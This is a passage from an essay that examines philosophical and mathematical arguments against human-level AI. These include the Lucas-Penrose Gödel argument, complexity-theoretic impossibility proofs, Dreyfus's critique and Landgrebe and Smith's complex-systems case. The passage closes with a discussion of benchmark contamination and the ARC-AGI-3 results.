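F can formalize this reasoning and so prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that F is consistent, it would have a proof of G, which a consistent system cannot have. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, a result known as the second incompleteness theorem. A stronger system may be able to prove that F is consistent. For example, standard set theory proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and so proves their Gödel sentence, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

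### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer. The steps are:

1. Suppose a machine could match a mathematician at establishing truths of arithmetic. Then some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that she could ever establish.
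2. She can see that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, its sentence G is true and F cannot prove it.
4. She can therefore establish G.
5. So she can establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts step 1.

Lucas presented this as a contest in which his opponent describes a machine and Lucas finds a truth that the machine cannot prove. If the opponent adds that truth to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas wins again.

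Step 3 gives the mathematician no advantage, because F can prove the same conditional statement. The argument therefore depends on step 2. Here F is a complete description of whatever a mathematician could ever come to accept, and it might be as long and opaque as the weights of a large neural network. Experts have wrongly thought that far simpler systems were consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic. In 1902, while the second volume of his work on it was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940 that another logician soon proved inconsistent.

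### Replies to Lucas and Penrose

Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In 1950 he accepted that any particular machine has limits of this kind, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. He had said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem guarantees a true but unprovable sentence only for a consistent system. A machine that conjectures, makes mistakes and corrects some of them may be inconsistent, and so may a mathematician.

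In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence that poses the same problem for Lucas as G does for F: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

McCarthy replied, in a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, that Penrose had too narrow an idea of what a program can do. A program that derives theorems from one fixed set of axioms can never prove their Gödel sentence, although such sentences hardly ever matter in ordinary mathematics. But a program can also reason about axiom systems from outside, as logicians do, and adopt a stronger one. As Lucas would point out, the larger program, including the part that chooses the axioms, is still a machine and has its own Gödel sentence.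 But to establish that this new sentence is true, Lucas must know that the larger program is consistent, and he has no better way to find out than before.

The logician Solomon Feferman, who edited Gödel's collected works, found a series of technical errors in Penrose's book. Penrose accepted corrections but maintained that they did not affect his main argument. Feferman later objected more generally that the argument confuses how mathematicians think with what they produce. He agreed with Penrose that mathematicians do not find proofs by working through the consequences of a formal system. But their thinking could still be mechanical. A language model, for example, does not derive its answers from axioms, yet every step of its computation is arithmetic.

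Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued from his theorems that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are fairly simple kinds of arithmetical problems that no human could ever solve by any proof, or both. He believed that the mind does surpass machines, but he did not think he had proved it. Hao Wang recorded a further remark by Gödel that, given what had been proved, a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and people might even discover it by experiment, though they could not prove that it was equivalent.

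### Penrose's answer

Penrose knew that mathematicians make mistakes, but he replied that they can correct them and that his argument concerned what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful checking. He also stated a narrower conclusion than Lucas did, that human mathematicians do not find truth by using an algorithm they can know to be sound (one that proves only true statements). This allows for the possibility that they use an algorithm whose soundness nobody can know. Penrose thought it implausible that natural selection would have produced such an algorithm, since our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics.

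He also considered robots that learn mathematics. He argued that people would know the rules used to train such a robot and could in principle derive from them a formal system that covers everything the robot would ever firmly assert. The derivation may be possible, but it does not help with step 2. Engineers know exactly how gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, but they cannot tell from this whether the trained network will contradict itself.

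*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which is meant to work without inspecting F. A mathematician, Ada, supposes that she is F. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the assumption that Ada is F. The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true. Ada reached this conclusion using only her own reasoning and that assumption, so F′ should be able to reach it too. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so Ada concludes that she is not F.

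In a review of the book, Chalmers traced the error to Ada's claim to know that her own reasoning is sound. That claim alone leads to a contradiction. Let S be the sentence "Ada can never establish S", and suppose that Ada can tell what she has established.

- If Ada established S, she would also establish that she had done so, which contradicts S. She would be inconsistent.
- So if Ada is consistent, she never establishes S, and S is true.
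- Ada can follow this reasoning. If she also knows that she is consistent, she has now established S, and by the first step she is inconsistent after all.

No step assumes that Ada is a machine. The contradiction arises for any reasoner who is certain of her own consistency and can reflect on her own conclusions, so Penrose cannot attribute it to the assumption that Ada is F. Penrose answered that he meant his argument to cover only simple statements of arithmetic, not statements about a mathematician's own beliefs. But the argument requires Ada to know that her beliefs are sound, which is a statement about her beliefs. Chalmers's objection seems decisive. People may well be consistent, and may have good reason to think so, but they do not have the certainty that the proof requires.

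Penrose's positive proposal starts from quantum theory, in which a particle can be in a combination of two positions until a measurement finds it in one of them. He suggests that gravity causes this change after a time of about ħ/E, where E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of matter, and that the outcome is neither random nor computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the brain uses this process in microtubules, thin protein tubes inside its cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that warm brain tissue would destroy such quantum states in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times faster than a neuron fires. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the figures. More seriously, the proposal has no equations for the non-computable part and does not explain why the outcomes should favour true mathematics over false.

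### If the argument were sound

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their conclusion would do little to weaken the claim that machines can match and exceed human intellectual performance. As Chalmers noted, engineers might build a device that exploits the same physics as the brain. And the only specific task at which the argument predicts a machine would fail is proving its own Gödel sentence, which for any sophisticated machine would be enormously long and of no interest except as a Gödel sentence.

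Theorems about what is computable concern infinite collections of questions. Everything mathematicians will ever write amounts to a finite text, and for any finite text there is a program that prints it. This doesn't show how to build a machine mathematician, because someone would need the text before writing the program. But it does mean that non-computability alone cannot limit how well a machine does on a finite series of problems. Any such limit would have to come from how much computation the problems require.

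### Systems that are accurate and trusted

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses Gödel's method to prove that, under strict definitions of these terms, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may reply "don't know". It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

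The proof is easiest for a system A that always finishes and uses no randomness. Consider a program P that runs A on P's own code to check whether P eventually stops. If A answers "it stops", P runs forever. If A gives any other answer, P stops at once. The answer "it stops" would therefore be false, so an accurate A never gives it, and P stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this proof and know that P stops, but A cannot give the right answer. Training A to handle P produces a different system, A′, which fails on a new program built around A′ in the same way.

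Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that might enter a harmful state, which matters to anyone who hopes to have AI certify the safety of software. They also show that, for any number of steps T, there is a search problem that A cannot solve in much less than T steps, although the human proof of the answer has the same length for every T. A similar limit holds even if A may occasionally be wrong. If A always finishes, and the probabilities it states are within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent and on which A has to abstain.

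The human advantage in this theorem comes from the definition of a provable solution, which lets people use their trust in A as a premise. A can also prove that P stops if A is accurate, but it cannot assume its own accuracy to conclude that P stops. People are in the same position when a program consults them. Suppose an expert, Alice, never gives a wrong answer, and a program sends her its code and runs for ever if she replies that it will stop. Colleagues who trust Alice know that the program will stop, but she cannot give that answer herself. By the same definition, Alice lacks human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are superior, and they accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem is a problem for anyone who wants a machine that is both fully general and never wrong, but it does not prevent a machine from making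 fewer mistakes than people do.

### Could learning human behaviour be intractable?

A problem can be solvable in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size *n*. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish *n*² steps in ten microseconds, but would need about 40 trillion years for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

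NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. One example is whether a school can fit its classes into thirty periods without a clash, since a finished timetable is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this belief, written P ≠ NP, is unproved.

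Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that making a human-like AI by learning from data is intractable in this sense. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not dispute that such a machine is possible in principle. They dispute the inference that engineers can therefore build one.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of situations and of what people do in them. A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

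Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is 1/*n*, then for *n* = 1,000 the program's behaviour has to be human-like only 50.1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia may also fail on some attempts, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

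Van Rooij and colleagues make their imagined engineer's task easier in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. They argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be harder still for real engineers, who work with messy data scraped from the internet.

The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. The solver receives examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts them appreciably better than chance. The problem is to tell which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, anyone could feed Hirahara's examples into it, with the strings as "situations" and the labels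 as "behaviours", and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat chance, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second would be. That would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem so, given the usual assumptions about such problems, Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They apply this to separate abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way of learning the pieces and joining them would also be a fast way of learning the whole.

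### Which distribution of behaviour?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this proof. The informal statement of the problem concerns the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often people do what in which situations. But the proof needs a learning method that works for any distribution a fast process could generate, since only then is it guaranteed to work for Hirahara's examples. A method might learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on Hirahara's strings. It would then not solve an NP-hard problem, so there would be no contradiction.

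Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were valid, would also rule out things machines can already do. Nothing in it depends on people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, and prove that no network can learn to label them. Networks have done so since 2012. One could even prove that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The theorem does establish that some patterns that are easy to generate, such as codes designed to look random, are too hard to learn, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

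The same mistake is easy to see in satisfiability (SAT), a more familiar problem in which one must decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. The general problem is NP-hard, but a simple method solves it quickly if no condition mentions more than two variables. So the general difficulty of SAT does not show that a particular case is hard, because that depends on the structure of the case. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar.

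According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij stresses that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast process can generate. Guerzhoy answers that countless distributions of this kind still look nothing like human behaviour. A defender of the theorem might also point out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose results are unpredictable. For example, a learner who saw only a person's encrypted messages, without the key, could not predict the next one. But no human observer could either, and the task may become easy if the data include the person's working. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, restates the theorem for psychologists, treats it as established and does not address the objection.

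Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can prove that human behaviour is hard to learn without an exact mathematical description of it, which does not exist. A proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into particular learning methods, such as the assumption in image-recognition networks that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Such assumptions make some patterns much easier to learn than others, and nobody yet knows which ones suit human thought. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour has been proved easy to learn, and no such proof exists.

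Even a repaired theorem would not rule out machines that perform as well as people. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" systems as though the two were the same, but their formula counts a behaviour as correct only if a human might show it. To match human performance, a machine need only get results as good as people's, by whatever behaviour. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess and Go without seeing any human games, and often played moves that no human would have chosen. Moreover, intractability describes how the required computation grows as *n* increases, not how much is needed for the situations of limited size that people actually face.

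Human-level ability has already arisen on Earth, which is a further difficulty for anyone who holds that producing it is intractable. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) considers the claim that, if P ≠ NP, no physical process could produce such ability in a reasonable time. He argues that if this claim is true, either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident that we notice only because we are here. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident. A simpler response is to drop the assumption that human intelligence is a worst case. Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately, which suggests that natural selection did not need astronomical luck, at least for the earlier stages.

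### Are proofs inherently hard to find?

Results about difficulty apply most directly to mathematics itself. Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions. They treat finding proofs as the general problem of deciding whether any given statement follows from the accepted axioms. The work of Gödel, Church and Turing shows that no algorithm can do this for every statement. A computer can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. It will eventually find a proof if the statement is a theorem, but it may search forever if not.

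Limiting the length of the proof makes the search finite, but the resulting problem is NP-hard. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before the theory of NP existed, Gödel considered how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length *n*. He wrote that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², machines could entirely take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

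Dean and Naibo examined three cases in which computers had settled open questions or improved known results: a theorem prover's solution to a problem in algebra in 1996, an exhaustive search in number theory in 2016, and a language model's improvement to a bound in combinatorics, published in 2024. They classed all three as refined brute-force search, and observed that each result has a simple logical form that a single finite object can establish. They expected AI's foreseeable results to be of the same kind, but they wrote before the AI-created proofs of 2026. Many famous questions are not of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis, which they mention, amounts to a statement about infinitely many cases, so no single example could establish it.

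Dean and Naibo's theoretical argument concerns methods that work for every statement, so it does not imply that any particular problem will stay unsolved. Mathematicians have no such method either, and Dean and Naibo say that open questions will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that they are hard for people. McCarthy had made this point against Penrose in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*. He argued that people solve mathematical problems all the time but cannot guarantee to solve arbitrary ones, and that AI needs only algorithms as capable as people are.

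If the brain is a mechanism that a computer can imitate, every theorem about what algorithms cannot do also applies to the brain. These limits give people an advantage over machines only if people are exempt from them, which Lucas and Penrose tried and failed to prove. Worst-case results are therefore a poor basis for predicting that machines will fall short of people, though they are some reason to expect that some problems will always be beyond both.

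These results also give little indication of how machines and people will compare on the problems they can solve. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, argues that machines and people can differ widely in what they solve while obeying the same theorems, because machines can use more resources and many useful problems are easier than the worst case of their kind. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests that AI and other advances already bring most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP.

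How far this can go in mathematics depends on whether the questions mathematicians choose to study are easier than arbitrary ones, which Dean and Naibo raise but leave open. Special cases can be much easier. To test whether a number of the form 2^*m* − 1 is prime, for an odd prime *m*, one can start with 4 and repeatedly square, subtract 2 and keep the remainder on division by the number. The number is prime exactly when the result after *m* − 2 rounds is 0. For 31, where *m* = 5, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0. This test can handle numbers with tens of millions of digits, far more than any method for general numbers can. If the questions that interest mathematicians have comparable structure, a machine that learns to recognise it could make a lot of progress without ever meeting the worst case.

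## The objection that human skill cannot be captured in a model

Mathematics has exact rules, but most of what people do with their intelligence does not. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say what has changed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his case against AI on abilities of this kind, first in a 1965 report and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Landgrebe and Smith have since given the objection a mathematical form.

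### Dreyfus on know-how

Dreyfus argued that skill and common sense rest on know-how that people acquire by having bodies and living among other people, and that no list of facts and rules can capture this know-how. An instructor may tell a learner driver to change gear at certain speeds, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and changes at a different speed on a hill without consulting any rule.

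One could reply that the experienced driver unconsciously follows more complicated rules. Dreyfus answered that a rule is no use until someone recognises that it applies to the present situation. If recognising this takes another rule, that rule has to be applied too, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they simply see what matters. They know what a chair is, for instance, because they get tired and their knees bend.

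Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of explicit rules. MYCIN had no common sense, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to write down the common-sense knowledge that such programs lacked. According to American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), his database, Cyc, came to hold millions of common-sense facts but never got an expert system to behave like a human. Builders of expert systems also found that specialists often could not put their expertise into rules. But rules can be enough when a task has exact constraints. XCON, an expert system that configured customers' computers, was saving its owner about $25 million a year by 1986.

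However, nobody gives trained networks rules for the task. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that these networks model just the kind of knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. The chess network that reaches grandmaster strength without calculating any replies is a good example, since Dreyfus held that masters mostly see the right move rather than work it out.

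Dreyfus later accepted that networks escape the regress of rules, and objected instead to how they generalise. Any finite set of examples can be generalised in many ways. He suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it treated the same things as similar, which might require something like a human body and human needs. Networks do sometimes generalise strangely. A few pieces of tape can make a road-sign recogniser label a stop sign as a speed limit, and an amateur beat a leading Go program by surrounding a ring of its stones. But a machine that generalises differently from people may still get better results overall, as that Go program does against ordinary play.

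The lack of a body matters less for intellectual work than Dreyfus expected. A language model can explain why an upturned bucket will do as a seat and a cactus will not, because people have written so much about what they learned through physical experience. They have written little about some know-how, such as how hard to grip an egg. Landgrebe and Smith hold that all other intelligence depends on this practical kind and that nobody could ever collect training data for it. Robots can collect some by trying things, though it is uncertain how much they can learn this way.

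### Complex systems

Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Landgrebe founded a German AI company. They published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. In October 2026 they defended the argument against newer evidence. Saba (2022), in a review of the same title, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

They divide systems into two kinds. Equations capture the behaviour of a logic system, such as a pendulum clock. A complex system has properties that defeat this treatment, of which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven:

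- Its boundaries and parts change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act at once.
- A supply of energy keeps it away from equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on its context.
- Small differences grow into large ones.
- It is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over many cases do not predict how one case will develop.

The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Landgrebe and Smith add the human brain, conversation and nearly everything else in nature.

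Their main argument is that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer cannot reproduce what a system does unless someone can obtain an adequate model of it, meaning one whose predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. People are complex systems and live among complex systems, which they argue cannot be modeled adequately. They conclude that no machine will have general intelligence. Faster hardware would not supply the missing model. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus".

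### Ergodicity

The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. A process *X*(*t*) is ergodic if

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average over one very long run, and the right side is the average over all possible runs. Throws of a die meet this condition, since one die thrown six thousand times and six thousand dice thrown once will both average about 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the average over time never settles on a value.

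Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, the factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But in the long run each player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her wealth therefore changes by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

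After two rounds, £100 is equally likely to have become £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, but three out of four players have lost money. After a thousand rounds, only about one player in seven thousand is ahead, and the average keeps rising because those few are extremely rich.

Machine learning relies on averages too, since training lowers a program's average error on its examples. A low average error reliably predicts future success only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A program that has learned a city's taxi fares will be wrong once the city raises them. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is later used. Landgrebe and Smith claim that distribution shift is unavoidable wherever people are involved, because the statistics of human life never become stable.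 For the same reason, they doubt that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function, and so they consider it irrelevant that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

Distribution shift is a common cause of failure, but the conclusion is much too strong. Non-ergodicity alone does not make a process hard to model or handle. Anyone who knows the rules of Peters's gamble can stake only a quarter of her wealth each round. A win and a loss then multiply her wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so she gains about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, where the odds are unknown and keep changing. In that case the difficulty comes from the odds, and people have to face it too.

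A system can succeed without a guarantee of success. The weather is a standard example of a complex system, and in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on about forty years of past weather, forecast the next ten days better than the leading physics-based system on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. Neither GraphCast nor any other forecaster can predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

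### Their answer to the simulation argument

In reply to the simulation argument, Landgrebe and Smith point out that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, the starting state covers roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody could measure all this. This is a stronger reply than saying that the physical Church-Turing thesis is only a conjecture. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, and would be no better at forecasting an open environment.

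This answer shifts their objection from premise 2, that a computer can carry out the mechanisms of intelligence, to premise 3, that people can find those mechanisms. They themselves write that their view is compatible with simulability in principle. Their argument therefore does not establish the mathematical impossibility they claim.

The number of particles is an obstacle only to copying every particle, and the fly model of Shiu and colleagues suggests that a much coarser copy may be enough. An emulated accountant also would not need to foresee the next recession to do the job as well as the original.

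Simon makes a related point by comparing brains to hurricanes. Meteorologists may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. The difficulty of copying a particular person's brain is a problem for anyone who hopes to live on as software, but engineers who want to build a machine with human-level intelligence need only produce another system of that type. Simon grants that someone still has to show this can be done.

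### Whether a machine needs the model at all

The argument assumes that a machine must contain an adequate model either of the brain or of the world around it. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, rejects the demand for a model of the brain, arguing that human-level intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it, by whatever method works. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that driverless cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers have no such reliability, and that the important comparison is the total number of serious accidents.

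Proponents of this objection deny that they ever asked for a perfect model. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar foraging problem at the first attempt. That may be true, but AlphaZero's engineers neither had nor needed a model of how grandmasters think.

Simon answers the demand for a model of the world with a dilemma. If people cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes, they do so with rough and often mistaken models, of which computer forecasts are among the best, so rough models are enough. If people don't cope, a machine can match them without coping either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the argument Simon criticises has a flaw, but say they never made that argument.

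They define intelligence as responding adequately to new situations without any preparation, and they say the brain does this. As strict materialists, they must also hold that a physical system does it, which raises the question of why no other physical system could. They answer that people can build machines only from mathematics, and that the human mind cannot create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, even with the help of training.

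Rapaport objects that the failure to do something so far does not show that it cannot be done. Before Newton and Leibniz, a physicist could have surveyed all the known methods and concluded that mathematics could not describe the motions of the planets. Smith compared the hope for new methods to a belief in perpetual motion machines. Rapaport replies that physicists have independent grounds for ruling out those machines, but whether such grounds exist for AI is the question in dispute.

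A simpler difficulty with the objection is that intelligence can be produced without a model of it. Natural selection produced the brain without any mathematics, parents produce new intelligent beings without a model of one, and engineers can train a network without a theory of the finished product. Landgrebe and Smith would say that a trained network is still a logic system, because it is just a very long formula.

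Simon doubts that this rules out complexity. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, patterns arise that arguably have all seven properties. Gradient descent is also non-ergodic, since a network can get stuck in one region of possible weights and never reach the others. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of a complex system. But a claim about performance requires only that the output be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith grant that AlphaGo is better at Go than any human, but they don't call it intelligent because it cannot solve kinds of problem that are new to it. Much of the dispute can therefore be settled by experiment.

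### The prediction, and the trouble with benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith openly predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing their material and keep it out of training. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, that is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, while training sets run to trillions of tokens, so models constantly receive and handle new sequences. The prediction is worth testing only if it concerns unfamiliar kinds of problem.

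As evidence they cite Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that the reasoning models of the time failed completely once puzzles passed a certain difficulty. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, appears in many programming textbooks and takes 1,023 moves to solve with ten discs, so length is a more likely cause of that failure than unfamiliarity. The models failed after far fewer moves on a less common river-crossing puzzle, which fits the prediction better.

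Meanwhile, models had been getting high scores on many benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith attribute much of this to contamination, which occurs when the training data includes test questions or answers. Some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. Developers can also inflate a score by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

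Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its solution passes tests it was not given. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

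OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but that was only introduced in a later release of the software.

Of these faults, memorisation raises the score and tests that reject correct work lower it. The flawed problems in the audit make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved every other problem, without guessing or remembering the hidden requirements, would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent. By then the benchmark could measure little further progress, but its results did not show that the models could not program.

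Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored only about 23 per cent on a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, when it appeared, though they concede that its tasks were also longer and harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of the test then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws its earlier recommendation of the test. On that estimate, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were loose enough to accept incomplete repairs, and contamination may also have raised scores.

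Landgrebe and Smith write that a faulty test shows neither that an ability is present nor that it is absent, and models continue to make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. New mathematical results avoid contamination altogether, since a proof that did not exist cannot have leaked. Another way to avoid it is to give machines puzzles whose rules they have to discover.

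### ARC-AGI-3

The organisation ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently machines learn new skills. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the aim by trying things, then plan how to reach the aim. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

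Early results seemed to confirm Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on games outside the public set. These low scores were partly due to how the models had to play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company's next model scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. With these two settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

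The near-total failures did not last the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. When the system kept its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent. People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison with human players. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

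In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. When its reasoning was kept, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. This suggests that its main difficulty in the standard setup was retaining what it had worked out, rather than working it out.

Trial and error does not explain the result either. With its reasoning kept and at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented as it played. Its developers may have trained it on the public games or similar ones, so the general format may not have been new to it. But it still had to discover how each hidden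 game worked, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove that a machine was one. It warns that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules under which the same action always produces the same result, and that they do not represent the real world's complexity and open-endedness. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, each game is a logic system. Their claim about constantly changing surroundings needs a different test, perhaps months of running a business or managing a hospital ward, with people doing the same job for comparison because their experience also goes out of date.

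## Where machines match or exceed people in 2026, and where they do not

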